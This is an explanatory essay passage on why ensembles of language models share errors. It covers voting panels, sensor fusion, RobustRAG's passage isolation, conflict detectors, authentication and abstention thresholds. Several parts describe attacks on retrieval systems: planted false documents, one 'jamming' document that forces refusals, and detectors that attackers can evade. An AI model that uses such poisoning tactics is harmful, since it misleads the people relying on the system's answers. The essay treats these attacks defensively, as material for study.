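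In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote couldn't identify which. (Nor could a user have known which model was best without marking some answers first.)

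In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' correlation of 0.39 made them worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the panel overall, but nine independent judges who all agreed would be almost certainly right. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who disagreed on many of the sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings. However, the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different kind of task.

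Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, for rough numerical estimates, 30 answers from the same model were typically worth 1.08 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models would be worth about 1.65. This is consistent with the tax study, where repeated solving caught few contradictions.

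Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The correlation between leading models and openly available ones was only 0.07. But the most independent panel didn't always have the most accurate majority vote, presumably because its weaker members made more mistakes.

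Even a real drop in correlation can make little difference, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this joint rate to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. In one set of experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal states, the joint rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs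 than for pairs from one family.

Average correlation also can't show how often every model fails together. Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer four questions in either of these two ways:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in one case | None | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Wrong in the other case | A | B | C | All three |

In both cases, each model is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once, so the correlations are identical. But a majority vote gets one question right in the upper case and three in the lower. A perfect method of picking the right model for each question would get all four right in the upper case but only three in the lower.

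Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this limit for 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as expected from their pairwise correlations. So no method of choosing among their answers, including voting, could be right on more than 94.8% of the problems.

### Sensors that should cover for each other

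Some redundant systems combine their sources inside one network instead of taking a vote. For example, a self-driving car may use a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) shows why one sensor may not compensate for a fault in the other, even though both can detect an object.

Suppose a camera and a lidar measure the same quantity, and the correct output is 10 times that quantity. A network could give the camera's reading a weight of 1 and the lidar's a weight of 9, or give each a weight of 5. The two readings are equal on clean data, so both networks are perfectly accurate there, and that accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. But an error of 1 in the lidar reading shifts the first network's output by 9 and the second's by 5. The camera's reading is still intact, but it has too little weight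 to correct the error.

Kim and Ghosh propose training the network on the most harmful single fault. They alternate between training on clean data and adding noise to each source in turn, then adjusting the network to reduce the largest resulting error. The network learns to balance its sources, though not always with equal weights. For example, if a network uses a camera and a lidar, and only the lidar provides some other important information, the network should rely more on the camera for what both can measure. The method made an object detector more robust to noise in either sensor without making it worse on clean data. However, random noise is a milder test than an attacker who chooses the false reading.

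*Robult* (Nguyen, Kamboj and Do, 2025) also uses shared information to handle missing inputs. It trains a separate branch for each type of input to reproduce what the inputs have in common, while keeping what is unique to each. If an input is missing, the system combines the predictions from the other branches. This works because it is known which input is missing. But a corrupted input still has a branch, and nothing in this procedure excludes it.

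### What isolation costs

RobustRAG processes each passage separately, which lowered accuracy on questions that need facts from two documents. Suppose one passage says that Everest is the highest mountain, and another says that Hillary and Norgay were the first to climb Everest. Neither passage alone shows who first climbed the highest mountain.

Reading the passages in pairs would solve that problem, but it would double the attacker's share of the replies from 10% to 20%. Ten passages make 45 pairs, and a single false passage appears in nine of them. Only one pair contains both facts. The system would also need 45 model calls instead of 10.

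A vote can also reject a true minority report. For example, if nine of ten web pages give an outdated count of the countries that recognise same-sex marriage, the majority answer will be outdated too. A rule that only counts passages can't ignore a lone false page without also ignoring a lone true one. To tell them apart, the system needs other evidence, such as the date.

Extra calls can also add little. Kohli's nine judges needed about four calls per effective vote. Five judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four added only about 0.2.

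### Larger groups and fairer votes

Adding members to a group helps against an attacker who can corrupt only a fixed number of them, but it doesn't remove errors that the members share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that in a simple model with positively correlated errors, some chance of error remains no matter how large the committee gets.

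Another remedy is to count sources by origin. If five pages copied one report naming Fuji and two independent pages name Everest, Fuji wins an ordinary vote 5 to 2, but Everest wins 2 to 1 when each origin gets one vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies this idea to families of vision-language models. Its argument requires errors to be more correlated within families than between them, families to differ in size, and each family to be right more than half the time. If the five pages were independent but were treated as one origin, the rule would discard four useful votes.

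Sources with different origins may not be independent, since leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models in the same family. An attacker can also publish the same false claim under several names, so that one source looks like many.

A designer can instead choose members for their diversity. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks than groups of similar ability. On the hardest, Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they left more questions unanswered.

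Improving the individual model is often simpler. In the mathematics competition described in *Model Capability Dominates*, switching to a stronger model changed the score by 8 points, while changing the prompts, including giving different voters different reasoning strategies, changed it by at most 2. But a single model has no other models to disagree with, so that warning sign is lost, and an attacker has only one model to fool.

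### Safeguards that don't rely on counting

The table compares four additions to redundancy. A consistent falsehood is one that doesn't conflict with anything else in the input.

| Safeguard | Missing evidence | Contradiction | Consistent falsehood | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | No | Yes | No | With the contradiction gate, models abstained on 71% to 83% of contradictory tax cases |
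| Source authentication | Only with a signed list of contents | Shows who supplied each version | Only if the source is an impostor | None in these studies |
| List of required evidence | Yes | No | No | Checklists caught 25% to 37% of omissions in medical notes, with false alarms on 3% to 6% of intact notes |
| Abstention | If the system detects the gap | If the system detects the conflict | No | One jamming document made models refuse 28% to 73% of questions |

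Consistency checks can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of models about opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong but consistent, so the check finds nothing. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check found between 30% and 78% of the errors that the models shared in their written answers.

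For retrieval, *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector that measures separately whether two texts concern the same subject and whether they agree on the facts. The detector scored 84.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed conflicts and false alarms, compared with 71.2 for prompting. The paper also derives a formula for the overall error rate of a system with such a detector.

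Suppose 10% of questions come with false documents, which cause errors 90% of the time if a detector misses them. The system errs on 20% of questions that trigger an alarm and on 10% of clean questions that don't. Without a detector, its overall error rate is 18%. A detector that misses a fifth of the questions with false documents and raises false alarms on 5% of clean questions lowers this to about 12.9%. If an attacker writes documents that the detector always misses, the rate rises to about 18.5%, slightly worse than having no detector. This calculation assumes fixed error rates, which an attacker can change.

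Authentication can prevent someone from inventing a document and attributing it to a doctor, but a real doctor can still sign a false statement. A publisher could also sign a numbered list of its documents, so that readers can tell if one is missing. A list of required evidence can likewise reveal missing facts, but it doesn't show whether the facts supplied are true.

When a check finds a problem it can't resolve, the system can abstain. This makes it harder for an attacker to force a wrong answer, but can make it easier to force a refusal. Suppose five sources would all name Everest, and an attacker can make some of them name Fuji. The table shows how many sources the attacker must control.

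| Sources that must agree before the system answers | To force a wrong answer | To force a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five to agree gives the best protection against a wrong answer, but it lets one false source block every answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* therefore sets the voting threshold by weighing the harm of accepting a wrong answer against the harm of rejecting a right one, using error patterns measured in 28 language models.

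Refusing to give an output does little harm only if there is a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a similar disagreement disconnected the control system for the wing flaps and slats, but the crew could still land safely using backup procedures.
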